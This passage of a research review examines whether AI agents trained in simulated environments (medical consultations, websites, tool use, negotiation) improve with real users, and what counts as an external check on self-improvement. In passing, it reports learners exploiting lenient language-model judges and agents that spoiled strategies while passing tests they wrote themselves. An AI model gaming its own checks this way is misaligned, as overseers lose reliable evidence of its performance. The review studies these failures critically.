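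Zhang gave models 80 cases either as a complete description or as a visit in which they had to ask for the facts. Qwen-Turbo got 23 diagnoses fully right from the descriptions and only 8 in the visits. Kimi-K2.5, a stronger model, got 10 from the descriptions and 21 in the visits. Kimi-K2.5 had the higher overall grade in both formats, so its low count on the descriptions may partly reflect strict grading. Still, anyone choosing between the two by fully correct diagnoses from the descriptions would have picked Qwen-Turbo, which did worse in the visits. The Oxford study of people who asked language models for medical advice found a similar gap between a model's knowledge and its results in conversation.

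### Consultations with trained actors

Tu and colleagues gave Google's AMIE a more demanding test, in which human actors played the patients. They followed the format of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, which medical schools use to assess students. An actor learns a scenario with a medical history and symptoms, and the student conducts the consultation. The researchers used 149 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each one, an actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in random order and without being told which was which.

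AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than the physicians. Specialist physicians who reviewed the consultations rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. These measures covered history-taking, diagnosis, treatment decisions, communication and empathy.

Actors are a much better test of a doctor agent than another language model is. They react to what the doctor has just written, and they type in their own way, without the model's habits of speech. An agent that had learned only to recognise the phrases of its own simulated patients would probably do badly with actors. AMIE did well with them, so its conversational skill is unlikely to work only inside its simulator.

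But the format favoured AMIE. Its simulated consultations were set in "an online chat interface", as the prompts put it, so it had practised in the test's format thousands of times. The physicians normally saw or spoke to their patients, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians were unfamiliar with this kind of text chat. The critic used in AMIE's training also assessed empathy, professionalism and whether AMIE asked only a few questions at a time, which overlaps with the raters' criteria. Part of AMIE's lead may therefore come from better preparation for this test rather than better medical skill.

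The trial didn't include a version of AMIE without simulated practice, so we can't calculate how much of any gain in simulation carried over to the trial.

### Learning from hospital records

DxEvolve, a diagnostic agent from Renmin University of China, Baidu and several partners, applies a similar kind of memory to real cases. In *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston hospital with severe abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis (an inflammation of pouches in the bowel) or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder).

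The agent starts with the patient's history and decides what to request next, such as a physical examination, a blood test or a scan. The software then reveals the result from the record. After the diagnosis, the agent writes a note that describes the pattern of symptoms and advises which tests to order and how to interpret them. As in Agent Hospital, the model's weights stay the same and the software retrieves relevant notes for later patients. Unlike in Agent Hospital, the records contain findings from real patients and diagnoses made by hospital doctors.

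The researchers set aside 400 patients for testing and let the agent learn from the other 2,000. They compared it with an earlier system that also requests results step by step, and with DxEvolve without its notes. They then took the notes from Boston to the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing and tested the agent on the records of 293 patients there. The average improvements in accuracy, over several underlying models, were:

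| Test patients | Improvement over the earlier system | Improvement over DxEvolve without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 11.2% | 9.1% |
| Beijing, diseases in the notes, records translated into English | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| Beijing, original Chinese records | 11.9% | 6.3% |
| Beijing, diseases absent from the notes, translated | 17.1% | 4.5% |

The right-hand column measures the value of experience, because the conditions it compares differ only in the notes. The improvement of 10.2% in Beijing was almost as large as the one in Boston, but only about half of it came from what the agent had learned. The rest came from a better procedure for requesting and summarising results. The benefit of the notes fell from 9.1% in Boston to 5.0% in Beijing, so a little over half of it remained.

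One possible reason for the drop is that every Boston patient had one of the same four diseases. An agent could read 2,000 notes and learn that these are the only diagnoses worth considering, which would help in Boston but much less in a hospital whose patients have other diseases. Narrowing the diagnoses can't explain the whole benefit, because the notes also helped with liver abscesses and urinary tract infections, neither of which appeared among the patients the agent had learned from. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that some lessons are general. Advice about which tests to order first, for example, could plausibly help with many diseases.

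The agent also learned most of what it could from the first 1,000 patient records, which raised its accuracy by 8.97%. The next 1,000 raised it by only 0.9%. Weaker models stopped improving, while stronger ones continued to make small gains. Once an agent's gains have slowed like this, more patients help little unless they contain something new, which weakens one of the main arguments for simulation, that it supplies unlimited patients. DxEvolve may have reached this point unusually early because it had only four diseases to learn.

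On a smaller set of 80 patients, the best version of DxEvolve was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 88.8% for doctors in an earlier study, a difference of about one patient. The agent's task was harder in one respect, because it had to request each result while the doctors saw the complete record from the start. But the agent could use notes from thousands of patients with the same four diseases.

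Testing on patient records also has limits. If the hospital never did a certain scan, there is no result to show an agent that asks for it. These tests also don't measure how well DxEvolve would talk to a patient. The records include only people who reached a hospital and received one of the chosen diagnoses, but many people with stomach pain turn out to have something minor, and a useful doctor has to recognise that too.

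Neither DxEvolve nor Agent Hospital shows whether an agent learns more from simulated or real cases. Researchers could test this by building up memory from simulated patients in one copy of an agent and from hospital records in another, then testing both at a second hospital. Agent Hospital's MedQA results are weak evidence in favour of real material, since adding human-written questions improved the score with three of the four models.

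### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The strongest medical evidence comes from 100 patients who talked to AMIE before an urgent care appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues report the study in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). They ran it with Google funding from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which also supplied DxEvolve's records. Each patient described their problem to AMIE by text chat up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked questions and then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen and could stop it.

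Eight weeks after each patient's appointment, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's answers read the patient's chart and decided what the final diagnosis was. Two of the 100 patients had missed their appointments, leaving 98 for the analysis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 (90%). The match was among the top three for 73 patients and first for 55.

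The researchers also compared AMIE with the doctors who saw the patients. Other physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without being told whether AMIE or a doctor had produced them. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans scored higher on practicality and cost-effectiveness.

This comparison was uneven. The doctors could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's conversation before the appointment, while AMIE had only the chat. An examination and a medical record can help a doctor rule out more diseases, which may be why the doctors' plans involved less unnecessary work. The researchers also shortened the longer of each pair of diagnosis lists so that length wouldn't reveal the source, and this mostly removed possibilities from AMIE's list.

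AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to grade it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often depended on the judgment of the doctor at the appointment. Many of those doctors had read AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses. In 57% of the 44 survey responses from doctors who had seen the transcript or summary, the doctor said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. If a doctor accepted one of AMIE's suggestions for a cough that then cleared up by itself, AMIE would be scored as correct even if the suggestion was wrong.

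AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the unconfirmed cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed. This could be because AMIE's list influenced the doctors' diagnoses, or because the unconfirmed cases were easier. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and report that accuracy remained high in the confirmed cases, so this influence doesn't explain the overall result. A future study could avoid the problem by keeping AMIE's list from the doctors until they have recorded their own diagnosis.

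The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct, once because AMIE had referred to a past operation as a future one. One hundred conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of conversations went badly enough to stop, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, and participants had to have a computer and be able to use it. They were younger on average than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

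Brodeur and colleagues report that real patients tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Privacy presumably matters less to actors, who have no private medical facts to protect. Physicians who read the conversations also rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of concerns more highly than the patients did. A simulator whose judge learned from physicians' ratings could therefore overestimate how satisfied patients would be.

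The clinic results don't show that AMIE's self-play training works on real patients, because the 2025 version used in the clinic didn't have that training. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, until the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients. Neither model had medical fine-tuning. The team used simulated patients only to test and adjust AMIE's instructions, together with feedback from physicians. The 2024 version was trained on thousands of simulated consultations, but its trial included no real patients.

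By 2025, a general model with careful instructions did well enough for a clinic, so training on simulated consultations was no longer essential for this task, though it might still have improved the results. To measure its effect, a clinic could randomly assign patients to AMIE with or without that training and compare the diagnoses with charts from doctors who had seen neither version's suggestions.

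This study also had no group of patients who went to their appointments without talking to AMIE, so it can't show whether the conversations led to better treatment or faster recovery. Those outcomes also depend on whether someone acts correctly on the diagnoses AMIE lists. Doctors who had read the summaries found them helpful in 75% of their responses, and some told interviewers that patients arrived better prepared. These findings are promising for a feasibility study.

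Agent Hospital may also have been used with real patients. Liu and colleagues mention that it has been deployed but give no patient results, and Li and colleagues report tests only on simulated patients and examination questions. Evidence from a real hospital would be unusually easy to interpret because Agent Hospital stores its experience as text. The hospital could run the same model twice on every patient, once with the stored cases and rules and once without them, and compare both diagnoses with the one that doctors eventually confirmed. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the simulated practice helped with real patients.

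## Software, customer service and negotiation: gains in simulation against real use

Transfer from simulation to real use is easier to measure in software than in medicine. Researchers can test a model that practised on simulated web pages on a working website, where a mistaken order harms nobody, and a program can check whether the right order is in the database. They can also run the same test on a model that practised on the working site, a comparison that the medical studies lacked.

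In these studies, a "real" environment usually means the original software of a published test, not the open internet. WebArena is a set of working sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, that researchers run on their own servers. WebShop is a mock shop with 1.18 million real products, and ALFWorld is itself a simulated household. Chen and colleagues, who built the website simulator DreamGym, noticed that even WebArena's own exact grading misjudged some tasks.

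### DreamGym and its percentages

DreamGym's central part is an "experience model", a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the learner clicks or types something, the experience model receives the action, the task, the episode so far and a few similar steps from stored episodes. It writes out its reasoning about what the action should do, then produces the next page and a reward. The page is a plain list of elements such as products and buttons, without the HTML. The reward is 1 if the final step completes the task and 0 otherwise.

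The store starts with records from the real site and grows during practice. A task generator, which is the same model with another prompt, writes harder variations of the most useful tasks. If a task's $n$ attempts earn rewards $r^1,\dots,r^n$ with mean $\bar r$, its value is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r^i-\bar r\right)^2.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is highest when the learner succeeds half the time, which is also the target in GenEnv. Both the task generator and the written reasoning seem to matter, since removing either one lowered success on WebArena from 13.3% to 7.3%.

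Chen and colleagues trained three small models, each with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO. Averaged over the six combinations, the success rates in the original environments were:

| Test | Real practice only (%) | Simulated practice only (%) | Simulated practice, then some real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| ALFWorld | 69.5 | 63.9 | 70.9 |
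| WebArena | 6.4 | 11.8 | 12.2 |

The researchers report that DreamGym beats every alternative on WebArena by over 30%, which is a relative gain. In the closest case, DreamGym had a success rate of 10.0% and the best alternative 7.3%, a difference of 2.7 percentage points and a relative gain of 37%. One sentence in their paper says the success rates themselves exceed 30%, but no rate in the results is above 14.5%. The test used 165 WebArena tasks, so the average gain over real practice is about nine more tasks solved.

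Real practice on WebArena was also a weak baseline, because the researchers could run only four episodes at once, on four servers, and had to restart the sites by hand. The result therefore shows that practice on simulated pages can work better than practice on a real site that is awkward to practise on. On WebShop and ALFWorld, where real practice is easier, simulation alone did slightly worse on average.

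The other headline figure is a gain of over 40% for learners that trained in simulation and then in the real environment, compared with learners that trained only in the real environment, using less than 10% of the real data. The combined method took 5,000 real steps, about 6% of the 80,000 taken by the learners without simulation. Again the gain is relative, and it exceeds 40% only on WebArena, where it averages about 90%. It averages 9% on WebShop and 2% on ALFWorld.

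On WebArena, the real steps added little to the gains from simulation. WebShop provides better evidence for combining the two, since learners that started in simulation and finished with a little real practice did better on average than learners with only one kind. This may be the most useful finding for a company that can run only a little real practice.

DreamGym's "0" for real data refers only to the learner. For WebArena, the experience model had learned from 4,800 recorded episodes, many of them by the best agents on a public leaderboard. The researchers estimate about ten steps per episode, which gives roughly 48,000 real steps. Using existing records takes fewer resources than live practice, but a company with new software wouldn't have any.

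Some of what the learners picked up carried over to other websites. Learners that practised on simulated WebShop pages did better on WebArena than models fine-tuned on WebArena demonstrations, and the same was true in the other direction. The learners' performance dropped sharply when they moved from websites to ALFWorld's household tasks.

### Imagining a site without having seen it

*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Harvard that uses GPT-4o-mini to generate web pages and phone screens. After each action, the model predicts in a sentence what should appear, drafts the content in prose, and converts the draft into a list of elements with their screen positions. Fixed rules handle scrolling and other actions with predictable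 results. One version of UI-Simulator needs no records of the test site.

A teacher agent, also run by GPT-4o-mini, explores these screens with one small goal at a time, such as opening the account page and then checking past orders. Afterwards, the model writes an instruction that the teacher's actions would have fulfilled. The learner is fine-tuned on these instructions and actions, so it imitates the teacher's episodes rather than acting in its own.

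The versions differ in how much they had seen of the two test environments, WebArena and AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a mobile phone:

| Training | WebArena, 812 tasks (%) | AndroidWorld, 116 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34 | 0.0 |
| Version F: no contact with the test environment | 6.28 | 8.6 |
| Version R: looks up a small set of recorded steps | 6.40 | 12.9 |
| Version Grow-R: the same, with targeted choice of tasks | 7.14 | 13.4 |

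Version F raised the number of WebArena tasks solved from 19 to 51. Adding recorded steps in version R raised the total by only one more task on WebArena and five on AndroidWorld, so GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge of websites was enough for almost all of the WebArena gain. But the trained model still solved only about 6% of the WebArena tasks, while GPT-4o solved 13.1% without this training.

The researchers also ran their procedure in the real test environments to collect a similar number of episodes. The learner trained on these episodes solved only 4.31% of the WebArena tasks, fewer than the one trained on simulated pages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to dead ends in the real environments. A real shop returns an empty page if it doesn't stock what the teacher searches for, whereas a simulated one can stock anything. Account pages are also inaccessible without a login.

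Variety may also explain why version F's WebArena score fell less than a rival system's when the researchers shuffled the layout of the test pages. Version F's score fell from 6.28% to 5.54%, while that of OS-Genesis, which was trained on material collected in the real test environments, fell from 6.16% to 4.43%.

Simulated practice can also make a model worse. When the researchers removed the teacher's small goals, the teacher kept choosing the same one or two elements on a page. The learner then scored 1.72% on WebArena, lower than with no training.

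### Working tools, simulated customers

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and two American universities, describes two methods for simulating tools, such as a function that looks up a flight booking. In Simia-SFT, GPT-5 or o4-mini, both OpenAI models, receives one example conversation and a list of tools, and writes an entire new conversation, including the tools' responses. The learner takes no part in this conversation, so it is synthetic text rather than an episode. In Simia-RL, the learner acts, and o4-mini generates each tool's response and judges at the end whether the task succeeded.

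Simia saves the work of building an environment for training, but every version needed examples from a working environment to start. It expanded about 5,000 existing conversations about flights and shop orders into 90,000, and 76 office tasks into 30,000.

The most prominent result comes from τ²-Bench, a corrected successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. Fine-tuning on simulated conversations raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.9 to 58.9, above GPT-4o's 54.2. The test runs real code for the bookings and orders, but GPT-4.1 plays the customer, so the result is not evidence of how the model would do with real customers. Because language models played the customers in both training and testing, a model that relied on clear, patient messages would have lost few points for it. Zhou and colleagues tested τ-bench with 451 people and found that an agent can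 do noticeably worse when people play the customer.

The score of 58.9 shows that the agent can use the tools and follow company rules when GPT-4.1 simulates the customer, but an airline would still need to test it with real passengers.

OfficeBench is a cleaner test because its tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email, and no customer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 19.2 before training, 25.9 after fine-tuning on the 76 original examples, and 42.6 after fine-tuning on the simulated ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 49.6 when o4-mini imitated the office software, but only to 44.7 with the actual software.

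Li and colleagues explain this surprising result with an example. When the learner tried to book a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a short, fixed error message. The simulated software returned a message explaining that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break, which helped the learner correct the mistake. The learner still did better on the test, even though it could have come to depend on such explanations. The comparison covers only one model, so it is too early to conclude that training with simulated software generally works better.

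Most of Simia's advantage seems to come from having more examples. With equal numbers of examples, simulated conversations were about as useful as real ones on OfficeBench and AgentBench, and more useful on τ²-Bench. On AgentBench, a set of command-line, shopping and web-browsing tasks, the original examples raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 32.8 to 40.6. The much larger simulated set raised it only to 42.6.

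### Environments written as code

A language model can also write the environment as a program before training starts, instead of making up each response during practice. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 do this for 1,000 invented services, including shops, banks and travel sites. For each one, GPT-5 listed ten tasks a user might want done, designed a database to support them, and filled it with sample records. It then wrote the tools and a check for each task. If the code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The average service had 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code, and 100 services cost about $57 to generate.

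An environment written in code is more consistent than one simulated by a language model. If the learner cancels an order, the database stores the change, and the order is still cancelled twenty steps later. A model that generates each response may later treat the order as active. Running code is also much cheaper than calling a large model at every step.

The researchers compared the two approaches directly. They trained models on the same tasks with the same tools, but in one case the program responded and in the other GPT-5 imagined the response. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

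| Test | Untrained | GPT-5 imagines the responses | Code produces the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (choosing and calling functions) | 53.83 | 52.53 | 65.94 |
| τ²-Bench | 26.44 | 31.30 | 33.45 |
| MCP-Universe (working online tools) | 6.70 | 6.15 | 11.17 |

Practice with code-generated responses also led to better results than practice with responses simulated by GPT-5 on every test, for both a smaller and a larger model. In four of the nine comparisons, the model that practiced with GPT-5's responses did worse than it did without practice.

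This doesn't establish that code is better than language-model simulation. GPT-5 worked from a prompt, while DreamGym's experience model was trained on thousands of recorded episodes and could look up similar ones. The tasks also suited code, because the researchers deliberately chose services that mainly change records in a database.

Code can also be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined 100 of the services, it reported bugs in 83 of them and judged 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete. Such bugs are consistent, so they can penalise the right action every time. To limit their effect, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 make the final decision on each episode using both the transcript and the changes in the database. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.94 with this combined judge, 60.00 when code alone decided, and 55.46 when GPT-5 used only the transcript.

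The reward encouraged the learner to call a tool in every situation. The researchers suspect that this is why the 8-billion-parameter model's score on questions where it should not have called one fell from 76.42 to 70.80. A smaller model that practised in only ten environments did much worse than before training, probably because it had adapted to their peculiarities. Models that practised in 100 environments did better, and those that practised in 526 did better still.

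The argument for simulating environments with a language model is that some environments can't be written as a small program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that does this, gives search engines as an example. A program would need a copy of a large part of the web to answer arbitrary queries, whereas a model can invent plausible results for any query. Those results may be false, which matters little if the learner is practising how to refine a search but is a serious problem if it is supposed to learn the facts.

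Developers can check fairly well whether a simulated environment runs correctly. In their survey, Li and colleagues find much less research on measuring whether it resembles the real environment, and they suggest combining code with neural networks. UI-Simulator already does this on a small scale with its rules for scrolling.

### What developers report about their own models

Companies use simulated tools and users in training, but their accounts of this are hard to check. According to Wang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek created thousands of code-based environments for DeepSeek-V3.2 but released neither the environments nor the software that generates them. The UI-Simulator paper cites Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to support the view that agents need to practise in many different environments.

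*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes two simulators that the South Korean company Upstage built to train its model. One generates single tasks that require many steps with tools. The other simulates a user who adds requirements and asks follow-up questions after seeing the first results. The model scored 60 on τ²-Bench after training on this material alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning. A simulated user who reveals a request gradually is probably closer to a real customer than one who states it all at once, but τ²-Bench can't confirm this because its customers are simulated too.

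Code-built practice is growing in scale. *Agent-World* (2026) describes a system with nearly 2,000 environments. The learner first trains on 40,000 episodes generated by an in-house version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 model. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B finds material for the environments, writes the tasks and their grading code, and later diagnoses where the learner fails. The developers test the learner on 23 benchmarks, including several on programming and web search. This range of tests makes it harder for a learner to succeed by exploiting one simulator's quirks, but it does not show how the learner would deal with people.

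### Negotiators that practised on themselves

The clearest evidence about use with people comes from a small bargaining game. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only how much the items are worth to them. After discussing the split, each privately submits a proposal, and neither scores if the proposals are incompatible.

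In the ordinary version, a player's score is the value of their own items, up to 10. The researchers also made a cooperative version and a strictly competitive one by changing a single number. If $X$ is the value of a player's own items and $Y$ the value of the other player's, the reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y,$$

with $\lambda = 0$ for the ordinary game, $1$ for the cooperative one and $-1$ for strict competition. Two copies of the model played 500 games per round. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They then had 60 paid workers play against the untrained model and several of the trained versions in the ordinary and cooperative games. The workers earned 20 cents per point, so they had a reason to play well.

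| Game | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Transfer can be calculated here because all four scores needed are available. In the ordinary game, the score rose by 5.4 points in self-play and by 4.1 with people, so about 76% of the gain remained with people. In the cooperative game, 61% remained. These percentages may slightly overstate transfer, because the cooperative score of 11.6 was the best of the rounds tested, and scores with people had begun to decline before the tenth round.

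The model mostly learned to finish the game. Before training, only 6.8% of its games against itself ended in a valid agreement, because it invented items, contradicted itself or submitted impossible proposals. After ten rounds of training on the ordinary game, it reached agreement in 96.4% of games with a copy of itself and 76.5% of games with people.

Among games that ended in agreement, scores still rose with training in self-play but not with people, where the correlation between training rounds and score was −0.04. The model's improvement at following the rules carried over to human partners, but its improvement at dividing items didn't.

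In the cooperative game, the model's conversations grew much longer, since both sides gained by sharing everything they knew. Practice with a copy hid the problem this caused, because a copy processes every message in full. Some of the human players didn't read the longest messages to the end, and then submitted proposals that didn't fit.

Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version of the game. In theory, it works best when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in Go, but here that left the players little reason to agree on anything. The model learned to reach agreements with itself but made no progress against GPT-4 in 100 games per round. The researchers didn't test it on people because early trials suggested that it would rarely reach agreement with them.

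Fine-tuning on 300 games between people, with no self-play, brought the ordinary-game score against people to 4.8, about as good as ten rounds of self-play. Adding two rounds of self-play raised it to 5.7. So it seems sensible to start with human examples where a few hundred exist. Much of the gain came from correcting basic errors, so a stronger model would have less to gain from the same practice. GPT-4 already averaged 4.3 in the ordinary game against itself without any training.

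### When the judge overrates the learner

Unlike Deal or No Deal, most social situations have no exact score. *SOTOPIA* (2023) describes a simulated social world in which each agent receives a character, a situation and a private goal, and a judge rates the conversation on several scales. Humans can also take part. In *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), Wang, Yu and colleagues used this world to train a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations that a language model had rated highly. They report that the trained model became as good at achieving social goals as an agent based on GPT-4.

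They also found that language-model judges overestimate agents trained specifically for social interaction. This error doesn't cancel out when researchers compare ratings from before and after training. Suppose a judge rates an untrained agent 0.5 points too high and a trained one 1.5 points too high. If the trained agent's rating is two points higher, half of the apparent gain is the judge's error. Selecting training conversations by such ratings makes this error likely, because the learner is trained on whatever the judge rates highly, including things that people don't like.

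Later studies involving people had mixed results. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues noticed an improvement only when the simulated user had learned from real conversations. Raters preferred Wei and colleagues' empathetic model, but they had read its conversations with simulated users, not talked to it about their own problems.

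## What counts as an external check, and what can be learned without one

When a language-model judge overrates the learner, more practice with the same judge cannot correct the error, so something else has to show that the ratings are wrong. A source of correction counts as an external check if it could contradict the learner on the point where the learner is wrong.

Whether a check counts as external depends on the mistake as well as the check itself. For example, a doctor agent might act on the false rule that pneumonia always causes a fever, and so miss the disease in elderly patients who don't have one.

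### What could correct the doctor agent

Running a piece of code shows what it does, whatever the learner expected, though it can't settle how pneumonia behaves. This covers only the cases someone tries, so it matters who chooses them. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes agents that revised their own strategies and wrote the tests for them. Weaker agents often spoiled a useful strategy but still passed their own easy tests. Stronger agents were steadier but could misjudge how well they would perform once conditions changed. The paper concludes that an agent should not be able to write, see or directly optimise the check that decides whether to accept a change.

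A patient's outcome can expose the mistake about fever. If the agent sends home an 80-year-old with a cough and a normal temperature, and an X-ray two days later shows pneumonia, the agent was wrong. But outcomes don't reveal every error. Most colds clear up whatever the doctor prescribes, so a patient who recovers after taking an unnecessary antibiotic looks the same as one cured by a useful antibiotic.

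An experienced physician could correct the agent much sooner, provided they form an independent opinion. Many doctors in AMIE's clinic study didn't form one, because they had read AMIE's suggestions first.

An encyclopedia that a model reads is a less certain check, because it can correct the mistake only if the entry mentions pneumonia without a fever and the model includes that detail in the cases it writes.

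A different model may not share the mistake, although many models learn from much the same text. Its answers help only where it is right and the learner is wrong. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, trained small models on their own selected answers to mathematics problems, then replaced some of these with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On competition problems, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.5%, the replacements raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 49.2% to 52.5%. On school problems, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.2%, the Llama model reached 88.7% by itself and 87.9% with the outside answers.

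A model that checks its own work can't correct anything it consistently gets wrong. For example, a model that always writes pneumonia patients with fevers will also look for a fever when it diagnoses them, and then judge the diagnosis correct. It can still catch occasional mistakes, because several attempts at a problem will usually agree on the right answer. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that a model trained on its own majority answers improved from 45.5% to 49.0% on a mathematics test in two rounds, then fell to 48.0% by the fifth. Self-criticism has worked less well. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews research in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it.

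An external check doesn't require a person. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a system that reads instruments and runs experiments can discover without human help that it is wrong. A system described as self-improving may or may not have an external check. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use "self-improvement" for any automated process that keeps building on its own results, even if outside verifiers or teacher models take part.

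### Agent Hospital's encyclopedia and AMIE's critic

In the revised Agent Hospital, the software chooses a disease and a model writes a patient from the encyclopedia entry on it. If the doctor agent confuses two diseases that the entries clearly distinguish, the patients will show the difference and the agent's diagnosis will not match the answer key. The encyclopedia is therefore an external check on the agent's knowledge of textbook descriptions of disease, as long as the model copies them faithfully. It does not check anything the entries omit, such as how often each symptom occurs.

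AMIE's critic is harder to classify because it was the same model as the doctor agent, with the same medical knowledge, but it also had access to the patient's diagnosis.

In AMIE's training, the critic was as reliable a check on the diagnosis as the web passages the model used to write the patient. If those passages described pneumonia without a fever and the model used that detail, the critic could expose the doctor agent's mistake. The critic was not an external check on anything it had to judge by its own standards, such as whether the doctor asked sensible questions or showed enough empathy. The real consultations and examination questions also used in training could correct it on some of these points.

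### Can simulation create expertise?

There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. Everything the role agents say comes from the models and their sources.
2. Training on what they say adds no fact that was absent from those models and sources.
3. Expertise requires such facts.

If all three premises hold, a model can't become an expert through simulated practice alone.

The first premise is true of simulated people, but many simulators also have parts that don't depend on a language model. Examples include the rules of Go and a working database that rejects a learner's request to cancel an order. The argument is therefore strongest where the simulator consists mainly of conversation, as in medicine.

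A theorem called the data-processing inequality supports the second premise. Let $M$ be the way a disease really behaves, $D$ the available observations, $B$ the background knowledge, and $Y$ whatever a learner produces from them. The mutual information $I(M;Y)$ measures how much $Y$ reveals about $M$. If the learner has no other access to $M$, then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B).$$

However long the role agents talk, they can't reveal more about the disease than their sources and weights already contain.

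But information can be present without being usable, as Zenil and colleagues also point out. In their example, a list of $n$ positions contains a single 1, and the learner has to find it. The complete list gives the answer away, but a learner that has inspected only $b$ positions has on average gained

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits of information. With 1,024 positions, this is 0 bits at the start, 5.5 bits halfway through and 10 bits at the end. The list hasn't changed, but the learner knows more because it has done more work.

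Practice can also help a model apply medical knowledge it already has. A model may be able to explain that ACE inhibitors sometimes cause swollen lips, yet fail to ask a patient with swollen lips which blood pressure pill she takes. A few hundred simulated consultations could train it to ask routinely, without teaching it any new medical facts.

Zenil and colleagues also tested this idea on sequences of zeros and ones. A small neural network given the first 16 digits predicted the next 64 with 54.4% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. A method that averaged over every rule consistent with the same 16 digits reached 74.8%. It needed no further observations, but it had the substantial advantage of a list of 11,250 candidate rules that included the right one.

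The third premise is too general. A medical student who has memorised a textbook has many of the facts an expert uses, but may still ask questions in a poor order or forget a question under pressure. Other kinds of expertise do require new facts. For example, a student can't learn how common malaria is in a particular town by rehearsing consultations.

Most skills combine the two:

| Skill | What role-play can improve | What has to come from outside |
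|---|---|---|
| Interviewing patients | Asking about medicines, travel and past illnesses | How real patients describe symptoms, and what they leave out |
| Diagnosis | Connecting findings with diseases the model knows about | How common each disease is among the clinic's patients |
| Choosing treatment | Applying known guidelines to a complicated case | Whether a new treatment works |
| Negotiation | Keeping track of offers and following the rules | What people will accept |

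The Deal or No Deal experiment fits this pattern, because what the model learned about following the rules carried over to human partners but its improvement at dividing the items didn't.

Interviewing is the most promising medical skill to practice through role-play, but simulation alone can teach only part of it. An agent can learn from simulation to ask about alcohol, but not whether a particular wording makes people answer honestly, because a simulated patient's answer is only the model's guess at how people would respond.

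### Why improvement slows as solving catches up with checking

A model that trains on its own answers without selecting among them has no reason to improve. Suppose it produces answers with distribution $Q$ and a successor with distribution $R$ learns to imitate them. The expected training loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R),$$

where the first term is fixed and the second measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$. The loss is lowest when the two are identical, so perfect training would reproduce the original model.

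A model can improve without an external check by selecting among its own answers. If it answers a question several times and picks the answer it judges best, it often does better than with a single attempt, because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Training on the chosen answers makes the model more likely to give such answers the first time.

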